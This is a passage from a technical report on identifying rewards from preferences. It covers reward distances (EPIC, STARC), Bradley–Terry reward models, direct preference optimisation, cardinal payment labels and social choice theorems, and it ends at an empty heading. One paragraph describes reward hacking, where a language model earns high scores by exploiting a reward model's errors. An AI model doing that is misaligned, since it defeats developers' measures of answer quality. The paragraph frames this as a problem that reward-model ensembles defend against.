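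EPIC's main attraction for transfer is that its random draws don't depend on the environment's dynamics. If the chosen distribution includes every possible step and the distance is zero, the two rewards differ only by shaping, scale and a constant. The same policies are then optimal for both rewards under any dynamics with the same discount factor, as long as the process never ends. If it can end, the constant may matter, as it did for the commuter. But EPIC treats the commuter's two versions of the train ride, 12 every day or 20 and 4, as different, even though they lead to the same behaviour while half of the trains are late.

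STARC, or standardised reward comparison, is a later family of distances by Joar Skalse and co-authors. It uses the dynamics of a particular environment to remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, then divides what is left by its size. One way to remove both is to fix a policy, compute the value V of each state under it, and replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) over next states S′. Two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in that environment the same way. A small distance also guarantees that a policy optimised for one reward loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

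That guarantee applies to only one environment. Suppose the fixed policy always takes short. In the original environment, the true reward and the averaged shaped reward both reduce to 0 for short, 0.6 for long and 0 for the last step, so the distance between them is zero. If the environment changes so that long ends at once, the true reward for long reduces to −3 and the shaped reward reduces to 1.5. After scaling, these become −1 and 1, which are as far apart as two rewards can be. Keeping the original dynamics but cutting the discount factor to 0.5 also gives −1 and 1.

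EPIC would have found a difference between these two rewards before the environment changed, since it also compares them on the step from long straight to the end. But EPIC's distance is an average over the chosen distribution of steps, so a rare error barely changes it. If a learned reward is wrong only about one doorway, and that doorway makes up one in ten thousand of the steps compared, the distance will be tiny. An agent could still go badly wrong in a building where every route passes through the doorway. Bounds on the loss therefore depend on how well the chosen distribution covers the steps that agents would take in the new environment.

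Neither distance narrows the class of compatible rewards. Researchers can compute how far a learned reward is from the true one only if they know the true reward, as in a benchmark where someone wrote it down. An engineer who has only demonstrations can measure just the distance between candidate rewards. STARC lets the engineer do this using the new dynamics. If two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well but are far apart under those dynamics, that is a reason to collect other data before using either.

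## Training a language model on pairwise comparisons

An engineer who cannot use demonstrations to tell two candidate rewards apart can ask people to compare behaviours instead. Developers of language models do this on a large scale. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, a labeller marks the better one, and the developers use many such labels to train the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages in the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a score r(x, y) to each answer y for a prompt x. Finally, they adjust the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

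In the terms used for the planning agent, the prompt is a starting state and the answer is a complete history, which the language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. The reward model scores whole answers, so its score corresponds to a return.

### From choice frequencies to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

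exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The Bradley-Terry model treats each comparison as a soft-optimal choice between two answers, where the probability of preferring one is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Suppose the prompt asks how to treat a minor burn. Answer A recommends cool running water, B recommends only seeing a doctor, and C recommends butter. If labellers prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time, A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, and B's is about 2 higher than C's. A's reward is therefore about 3 higher than C's, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time.

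Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these frequencies, and so do 103, 102 and 100. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only differences in rewards affect the probabilities. Labellers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so we can add a different constant C(x) to the rewards for each prompt x without changing the probabilities. No other change preserves them. If r and r′ give the same probabilities, the difference in reward between any answer y and some fixed answer y₀ is the same under both. So r′(x, y) − r(x, y) equals r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀), which depends only on x.

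In shaping terms, each prompt has its own unknown starting potential. Comparing histories from different starting states forced the states' potentials to be equal, and comparing answers to different prompts would do the same for the prompts' potentials. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend such comparisons for another reason. Under their assumptions, answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, so labellers make fewer mistakes. But a labeller comparing a poem with medical advice may not be sure what "better" means.

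### Why the constants do not affect the tuned model

In the last stage, developers look for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt,

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

The reference policy π₀ is the model before this stage. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀, which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

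π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π and the second is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the tuned policy. If the reference policy writes all answers equally often, this is the soft-optimal formula again.

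Adding C(x) to the rewards for a prompt x multiplies both the exponential for every response and Z(x) by exp[C(x)/β]. These factors cancel, so the tuned policy doesn't change.

Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, depends on this cancellation. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it takes a lot of computation. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences. Developers can therefore write the probability of each label in terms of the policy alone and fit the language model directly to the labels, without a separate reward model.

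Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, and β is 1. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0, log Z is 2.25. The tuned model then has implicit rewards of 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25, with the same gaps between them as the original rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of this form. Choosing that reward is a normalisation, which loses nothing if the only aim is to find the tuned policy. In their experiments on summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat the three-stage procedure.

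The constants do matter if developers combine several reward models by taking the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied such combinations as a defence against reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. If we add 10 to the second model's scores, the lowest scores are 1 and 0, and the first answer wins. If we add 10 to the first model's scores instead, the lowest scores are 0 and 2, and the second answer wins. The median has the same problem, but the mean does not, because a constant raises it equally for every answer. Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem by normalising the scores. During training, they penalise the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores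 for every prompt towards zero.

### Without the noise

Bradley–Terry estimates the size of a preference from how often labellers choose each answer, but labellers usually see each pair only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public arena where people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. A dataset for a reward model typically has half as many comparisons as answers, so each answer appears in only one comparison on average. The reward model must therefore estimate these frequencies by treating similar answers alike. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can do this and recover rewards up to a constant if the true reward varies smoothly enough and the Bradley–Terry formula is correct.

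The formula assumes that labellers' errors follow a logistic distribution with the same spread for every prompt. If the errors were Gaussian, the same frequencies would imply different gaps. Under the logistic assumption, a preference that labellers express 99.9 per cent of the time is 6.9 times as large as one they express 73 per cent of the time, but under the Gaussian one it is only 5.0 times as large.

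Without any assumption about noise, a label shows only that A is better than B. Even a complete set of labels determines the scores only up to a strictly increasing transformation, which can differ for each prompt. If the scores are positive, we could square those for the burn prompt and take logarithms of those for the next without changing either ranking. The developers are like an economist who has observed many shoppers and knows how each one ranks baskets, but not how much any of them gains.

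### Which decisions need more than a ranking

| Decision | Unknown constant for each prompt | Unknown monotone transformation for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Return the best of n answers to one prompt | harmless | harmless |
| Tune the model with a penalty | harmless | matters |
| Choose between models that do well on different prompts | harmless | matters |
| Add up the scores of several reward models | harmless | matters |
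| Take the lowest or median score of several reward models | matters | matters |

The first decision needs no training of the language model. The model writes n answers, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The next table compares this method with penalised tuning by showing the percentage chance that each gives A, B or C on the burn prompt, again with equal reference probabilities and β = 1.

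| Rewards of A, B and C | Best of 4 | Penalised tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 80.2%, 18.5%, 1.2% | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| 103, 102, 100 | 80.2%, 18.5%, 1.2% | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| 9, 4, 0 | 80.2%, 18.5%, 1.2% | 99.3%, 0.7%, 0.0% |

Squaring the rewards almost eliminates B from the tuned model's outputs. Changing β cannot undo this, because it rescales both reward gaps by the same factor, and squaring has changed their ratio from 1:2 to 5:4.

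Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve the order of answers, and they test ordinary classifiers as a replacement for Bradley–Terry. Their argument is right for methods that sample answers and keep the best, the use they have in mind, but it doesn't extend to penalised tuning. Developers can tune a model using only a ranking if they change the objective. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate the best of n, and its objective is unaffected by any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) gets the same invariance by replacing each reward with a calibrated one, which spreads the reference model's answers evenly between 0 and 1. By convention, this makes the gap between a middling answer and the best one equal for every prompt, even when the quality of the answer matters much more for one prompt than for another.

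Such methods achieve a high win rate, the share of comparisons in which the new answer beats an old one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal by this standard if n is well chosen, though best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking. Tolerating every monotone transformation of the reward does not protect a method from a reward model that ranks answers in the wrong order. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models built on networks from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first among the same 16 more than half the time.

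If developers do use penalised tuning, they have to choose a transformation, and using the raw Bradley–Terry scores is also a choice. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show an odd consequence of the raw scores. Suppose one answer beats a good reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. With β = 1, tuning on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, although a person might hardly notice the difference. They propose the transformed reward

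u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here y₀ is the reference answer, so σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)) is the probability that y beats it. The odds now rise by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Subtracting the reference answer's score is essential because it removes the unknown C(x) before the non-linear transformation, which would otherwise give different results for different values of C(x).

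The same transformation changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 90 per cent on harmlessness, and a second does so 45 and 99 per cent of the time. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both answers, so tuning on their sum favours neither. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so tuning favours the first by a factor of about 1.8. If judgements of the two qualities are independent, this product is the probability that an answer is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues tuned a small language model on both qualities and, according to a separate evaluator model, got better answers with the transformed scores at every strength of penalty they tried. The transformation follows from deciding that an answer should be good in both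 respects, and that "good" means better than the reference, because the comparisons alone give no reason to choose it over any other.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Suppose developers must choose between two versions of a model. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second has slightly better style on two others, so the second wins two of the three comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar example, in which the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2. With these values the first version is far better, but the three labels don't show it.

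They prove that no algorithm can solve this problem using only labels of the form "A is better than B". Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first better on one prompt and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers the first model and the other the second. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and it is wrong for one of them. This is the test from the beginning of the report, with the labels as f and the best model as g.

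The proof requires that some combinations of answers be unavailable. If developers could train a model that gave the best answer to every prompt, the rankings would identify it. In practice, improving some answers tends to make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation. The average fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

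*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) calculates how bad the result can be. It treats a language model as a set of m strategies it already has, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. The model cannot tell all prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy for many of them. Any algorithm that learns from noiseless comparisons, however many it gets, will for some utility function produce a model whose average utility is lower than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m.

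That is a worst case, but Zhao and colleagues think reasoning comes close to it. Checking work and backtracking make most answers a little longer and a few much better, so answers that include these steps lose many comparisons by a small margin and win a few by a large one. When Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the labeller on 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, it usually chose a correct answer without backtracking over a correct answer with it. The experiment supports only the claim about small losses, because it left out cases in which backtracking prevents a mistake.

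Whitfill and Slocum also work out what information would be enough. Suppose a developer's ranking of whole models satisfies the axioms of expected utility. A model assigns a lottery over answers to each prompt, so the ranking must follow some sum of the form

U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

Two reward functions r and r′ give the same ranking of models exactly when r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a positive. If the rankings match, the gambler's theorem implies that U′ = aU + c, where U and U′ are a model's expected rewards under r and r′ and c is a constant. Changing a model's answer to one prompt therefore changes U′ by a times as much as it changes U. It follows that r′(x, y) − a·r(x, y) is the same for every answer y to a given prompt x, and this difference is b(x).

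Ranking lotteries over answers to each prompt separately would leave a different multiplier for each prompt. Ranking whole models leaves one multiplier shared by all prompts, so the ranking also determines how much a better answer to one prompt is worth compared with a better answer to another.

The remaining constants b(x) are the same ones that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that Bradley–Terry scores measure how much an improvement matters. If they did, ordinary comparisons would be enough. Labellers might choose an answer without a glaring spelling mistake nearly 100 per cent of the time, and choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice just as often. Bradley–Terry would then give the two improvements the same value.

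### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their alternative is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, taken from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic and from the public Chatbot Arena. For some pairs, they stated the value relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. The labellers reported that this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing the better answer. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the better answer was worth 6.34. In another, both answers explained the nuclear family correctly, and the more formal one was worth 0.13.

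Whitfill and Slocum then modified direct preference optimisation. The standard method trains the model on which of two answers was preferred. Their cardinal version uses least squares to fit the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards to the stated payment. On pairs kept out of training, it predicted payments with 56 per cent less squared error than the standard method. This shows that the payments contain information, though the comparison favoured the cardinal method because it was trained to minimise that same error.

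They also found that the payments, taken together, are more concentrated around zero than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails, and they count this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That evidence seems weak to me, because Bradley–Terry describes how choices between the same two answers vary, and it allows the true differences between many pairs to have almost any distribution.

Their most direct test used two models whose answers differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The labellers also chose between the answers to each prompt and stated a payment. Each method then used the labels for individual prompts to determine which model to give more weight.

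| How often the method favoured the labeller's preferred model | All 401 cases | 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Standard | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The figures in the last column add up to more than 100 per cent because either choice counts as correct if the labeller likes both models equally. They correspond to 44 and 16 correct choices out of 48, so 12 cases were ties. The cardinal method was right in 32 of the other 36. This is good evidence that the payments contain information about trade-offs that the choices lack. But the effect may be inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising. The standard method also did well overall, which suggests that with three prompts, counting wins usually gives the right answer.

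The second experiment trained the language model Mistral-7B on a large set of answer pairs that another model had scored. The standard method used only which answer scored higher, while the cardinal method used the difference between the scores. The cardinal method reached a 50 per cent higher average score, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the standard method did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences. The labels were exact by construction, so the experiment shows how much perfect cardinal labels would help.

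The third experiment repeated the training with the labellers' real payments.

| Measure | Standard | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labellers' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on improvements of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on improvements of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
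| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if the cardinal method gave up some style for substance. However, agreement of 51 per cent is barely better than a coin toss, and both models lost to GPT-4 more than 94 per cent of the time. The results also depend heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, payment-weighted agreement was 75.6 per cent for the cardinal method and 47.2 per cent for the standard one. At 0.25, the figures were 28.2 and 22.8 per cent. The cardinal method was ahead each time. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

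### Is money a good scale?

Nobody in these experiments paid for a better answer. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support the view that stated and actual payments are not very different. The theorem about models also gives some protection, because if a labeller exaggerates every payment by the same factor, that factor is absorbed into the common scale a. Exaggerating only some kinds of payment would be a serious problem. For example, labellers might name high prices for medical accuracy because it seems the responsible thing to say, but pay much less if they had to.

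Their proof that payments identify the best model also assumes that utility is linear in money. Suppose a labeller has 100 dollars and values money by its square root, like the gambler who preferred a sure 49 dollars. This labeller would pay up to 19 dollars for an improvement worth 1 unit of utility, since √100 − √81 = 1, but only 75 dollars, rather than 95, for one worth 5 units, so the payments would understate the larger improvement by about a fifth. The error is negligible for sums that are small compared with the labeller's wealth, so the assumption is reasonable for most prompts. It is least reasonable for the rare prompts that motivated the method, where a bad answer could seriously damage someone's health.

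A more basic difficulty is that a payment measures what the answer is worth to the labeller, so a healthy labeller may not pay much for correct advice about a rare disease. Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preference as the one to learn, so the labellers would have to state what the developer ought to pay. They also divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which assumes that a typical improvement matters equally to all five labellers. Agreement was only about 67 per cent on a small set of pairs that several labellers saw.

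A model with 7 billion parameters is very small by current standards. A larger model may be able to improve more answers at once with fewer trade-offs, in which case the labels would matter less. The impossibility proof applies to models of any size, as long as some trade-offs remain.

### Do ordinary labels already show strength?

Developers may not need prices if other evidence, most obviously the noise in the choices, already shows how strong a preference is. Zhao and colleagues show how much this depends on what the scores mean. We can write the Bradley–Terry probability as u₁/(u₁ + u₂), with u = exp r. If the true utility is u instead of r, the labels are the same, but the unknown constant for each prompt becomes an unknown multiplier, because multiplying u₁ and u₂ by 10 leaves the probability unchanged. The developers then can't tell whether two answers differ by 0.1 or by 10. Zhao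 and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall in this case grows at least in proportion to m.

Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need an exact formula connecting speed to strength. It ranks comparisons by apparent strength, for example from one labeller's fastest decision to the slowest, and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to stronger preferences. This revives Pareto's idea of ranking transitions, which can give utility a cardinal scale.

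On simulated data, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals of preference strength on a real dataset with 227 labellers and four labels for each pair, and tested the resulting reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Using agreement among the four labellers raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using labellers' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help, possibly because they included time labellers spent on other questions.

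The signal that worked is close to the choice frequency that Bradley–Terry was meant to capture, so it has the same weakness. All four labellers would agree about a glaring spelling mistake, even if it mattered little. The benchmark also tests whether a reward model picks the better answer to a prompt, which requires only a ranking, so the 3-point gain doesn't show that the model learned how to trade one prompt off against another.

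Many datasets now include graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", which developers have converted to numbers in different ways. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring score gaps that were larger by 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the grade. Others have multiplied the training loss by 3, 2 or 1, or treated the grades as probabilities. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, for instance, interprets "slightly better" as a 60 per cent preference, and finds that finer grades and ties improve reward models. The first two approaches treat a grade as a size and the third treats it as a frequency, and the wording of the labels doesn't establish which is right.

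Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers from the data instead. They assume that a labeller chooses a grade according to where the difference in reward, plus some noise, falls among a series of thresholds, and they estimate the thresholds together with the rewards. They trained three language models on two datasets with seven grades. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average on the benchmark RewardBench in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and a simpler method did best in the other three. The symmetric version was much better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 test pairs, it was within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.7 per cent for the best alternative, which fitted thresholds only after training.

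Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their reward model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 87 per cent smaller than with plain Bradley–Terry. Some of this reduction may come from a change of scale. They have to penalise large thresholds because the thresholds and rewards could otherwise grow together without limit, and the penalty also keeps the gaps between rewards small.

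Their thresholds are the same for every prompt, so the model treats "significantly better" as an equally large improvement whether the prompt is about a burn or a limerick. If labellers use the words that way, graded labels supply the common scale that simple comparisons lack. But if they mean "significantly better, for a limerick", each prompt keeps its own scale and the trade-off between prompts remains unknown. Payments are less ambiguous because a dollar is the same unit for every prompt.

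Developers may not need a payment for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem from voting theory about choosing one of m strategies using rankings and a few numerical ratings. A number of ratings proportional to the square of log m is enough to keep the worst-case shortfall below a fixed factor, however large m is. The ratings must measure true utility, so a few careful valuations may be more useful than many hasty ones.

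## Choosing for several people at once

When Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each labeller's payments, they also decided how much influence each labeller should have, and they could not use the payments to check whether that decision was correct. Anyone who adds up several people's utilities must make the same kind of choice.

Suppose Maya and Leo have to agree on one holiday. Maya has the preferences of the traveller in the first example, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Leo ranks them in reverse, and his utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 1, 1/2 and 0. The table shows the sum of their utilities for each city under each of the three functions that represent Maya's ranking.

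| Maya's utility function | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3/4 + 1/2 = 1¼ | 1 + 0 = 1 | Bangkok |
| v | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Amsterdam and Cardiff |
| 4u + 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 1/2 = 4½ | 5 + 0 = 5 | Cardiff |

Replacing u with v doesn't change Maya's ranking of the cities, and replacing u with 4u + 1 doesn't even change her choices between gambles, yet both replacements change the result. In the last row, the result changes because the factor of 4 makes Maya's preferences count four times as much. The added 1 has no effect because it raises all three sums equally. If we can relabel each person's utilities separately, we can give any of the three cities the highest sum.

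Now suppose both friends rank Dublin below Bangkok. Bangkok is then a Pareto improvement on Dublin: better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Every relabelling keeps Bangkok above Dublin for both friends, so Bangkok always has the higher sum. A planner could rely on unanimous rankings alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that this rule often leaves options unranked. Maya and Leo disagree about every pair among the other three cities, so the rule can only eliminate Dublin.

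### What rankings alone allow

Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could supply the missing scale. We can watch Maya and Leo choose, and ask them how they feel, but no experiment shows that her satisfaction is greater than his. His 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997) retells a story in which an official explains utilitarianism to a Brahmin, who replies that it cannot be right because he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this reply but did not see how evidence could refute it. Multiplying the Brahmin's utilities by ten would not change any of his choices.

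Robbins nevertheless called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". He was willing to count people equally as long as economists admitted that this was an ethical assumption, which is close to what Hicks and Allen had proposed.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows how little anyone can do with rankings and no comparisons between people. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a social ranking. Arrow asked for five things:

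- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The social ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences society always follows.

No rule satisfies all five. Majority voting, for instance, can violate transitivity. If one voter's order is Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff, another's is Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam, and a third's is Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok, then majorities prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Amsterdam.

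One might hope that gambles would help, since they reveal each person's utility up to a positive affine transformation. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that they do not help if we still cannot compare people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, give a short argument. The social ranking of x and y can depend on only two numbers for each person, u(x) and u(y). Let F be any increasing function. If the two numbers differ, the affine function with slope

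a = [F(u(y)) − F(u(x))] / [u(y) − u(x)]

and a suitable constant agrees with F at both of them. (If they are equal, adding a constant is enough.) A rule that ignores every separate affine change must therefore ignore every separate monotone change as well, and Arrow's theorem applies again. What gambles add is the ratio of one utility difference to another, which takes at least three options to compute, and independence lets the rule look at only two.

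### Which rules each assumption permits

Sen's remedy was to start from utility functions instead of rankings, and to state exactly which changes to those functions carry no information. A social rule must then give the same ranking before and after any such change. In the terms used for a single chooser, the social decision must tolerate the ambiguity in people's utilities. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) and *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) set out which rules meet this requirement.

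| Changes that carry no information | What we can compare between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing function for each person | nothing | dictatorship |
| A separate scale and constant for each person | nothing | dictatorship |
| A common scale, with a separate constant for each person | gains and losses | the sum of utilities |
| One increasing function for everyone | levels | the utility at one position, such as the worst-off person's |
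| A common scale and a common constant | gains and levels | several, including the sum and the worst-off person's utility |

All five rows assume Arrow's other conditions except the ban on dictators. The last three also assume anonymity, meaning that swapping people's names makes no difference. Without anonymity, the third row would also allow weighted sums.

A small example shows how the third row leads to the sum. Suppose one option gives Maya 0 and Leo 6, and another gives Maya 4 and Leo 2. By anonymity, the second option is exactly as good as one that gives Maya 2 and Leo 4. Adding a separate constant to each person's utility doesn't change the ranking, so we can subtract 4 from Leo's utility throughout. The first option then gives Maya 0 and Leo 2, and the swapped version of the second gives Maya 2 and Leo 0. These differ only in who gets which utility, so the two original options are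 equally good. Similar steps work for any two options with equal sums, and if one sum is larger, that option is better by the Pareto principle.

The same freedom that leads to the sum prevents the rule from taking into account who is worse off. Someone who wanted to help the worse-off friend would choose 4 for Maya and 2 for Leo over 0 for Maya and 6 for Leo, because the lower utility is 2 in the first option and 0 in the second. But adding 10 to all of Maya's utilities makes Leo the worse-off friend in both options, and the second option becomes the better choice. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that the assumption about information already implies this indifference to how utility is distributed.

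Restrictions remain even when both gains and levels can be compared. Roberts supposes that society is indifferent between giving two people 10 each and giving them 8 and 14. Halving or doubling everyone's distance from 10 applies the same affine change to everyone, so society must also consider 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, just as good as 10 each. It therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Roberts distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from those that are merely unavailable. Researchers can look for data that would supply the unavailable ones.

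### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a sum by a different route. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three assumptions. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and so does society's. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and it is better for society if it is also better for someone. Society's utility function W is then

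W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are people's utility functions for gambles and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

This holds because society must be indifferent between two lotteries if every individual is. Society's expected utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion averages each individual's expected utility, and society's, in the same proportion. Only an affine function preserves these averages, and the Pareto condition makes its weights positive.

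Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because Harsanyi's theorem concerns one set of preferences at a time. It doesn't require society to keep the same weights if Maya changes her mind about Bangkok. Mongin (1994) proves a version that covers different sets of preferences together.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If Maya's utility function is u and Leo's weight is k times hers, the best holiday is Cardiff when k is below 1/2, Bangkok when it is between 1/2 and 1½, and Amsterdam when it is higher. We could multiply each utility function by its weight and call the result an unweighted sum, but Leo's utilities would then include the factor k. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012, first published in 1991) therefore calls Harsanyi's rules "weighted utilitarian". Greaves accepts this point and cites later theorems that derive equal weights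 by adding an anonymity axiom.

Sen and Weymark have a more basic objection: utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent choices between lotteries. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". The gambler whose halfway point between 0 and 100 dollars was 25 dollars in gambles and 40 in satisfaction shows how the two could differ. Suppose everyone's utility for gambles is the square root of their well-being. If two people have well-being of 100 and 0, their well-being totals 100 and their utilities for gambles total 10. If they have 36 each, the totals are 72 and 12. With equal weights, Harsanyi's rule therefore prefers 36 each, while a utilitarian who added up well-being would prefer 100 and 0.

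Sen made the point in 1976 through an imaginary conversation in which one speaker says that welfare numbers come from introspection and need not match anybody's observed behaviour. Harsanyi complained in a 1977 reply that Sen was proposing to follow the utilitarian formula while refusing to call it utilitarian, which he called a cumbersome kind of camouflage. Broome and Mathias Risse later used measurement theory to defend Harsanyi. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that they had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it met their objection.

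Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by treating the dispute as one about the meaning of a word. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" probably did not refer to any one cardinal scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but their usage did not determine how the sizes of such differences compared. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use choices between lotteries to make the word precise, and there was no other exact quantity he could have confused with it.

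Her conclusion seems right about the choice itself if we accept Harsanyi's axioms and have settled the weights. Society then prefers 36 each to 100 and 0, whatever we call the numbers. But the objection still matters to someone who believes in an independent scale of well-being, because they could use that scale to set the weights, or could reject an axiom that conflicts with the larger total. Peter Diamond raised another doubt in 1967, questioning whether society's ranking should satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If Maya and Leo have equal claims to the last ticket, a sum that counts them equally gives the same value to handing it to Maya as to tossing a coin, though the coin toss seems fairer.

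### Adding up learned rewards

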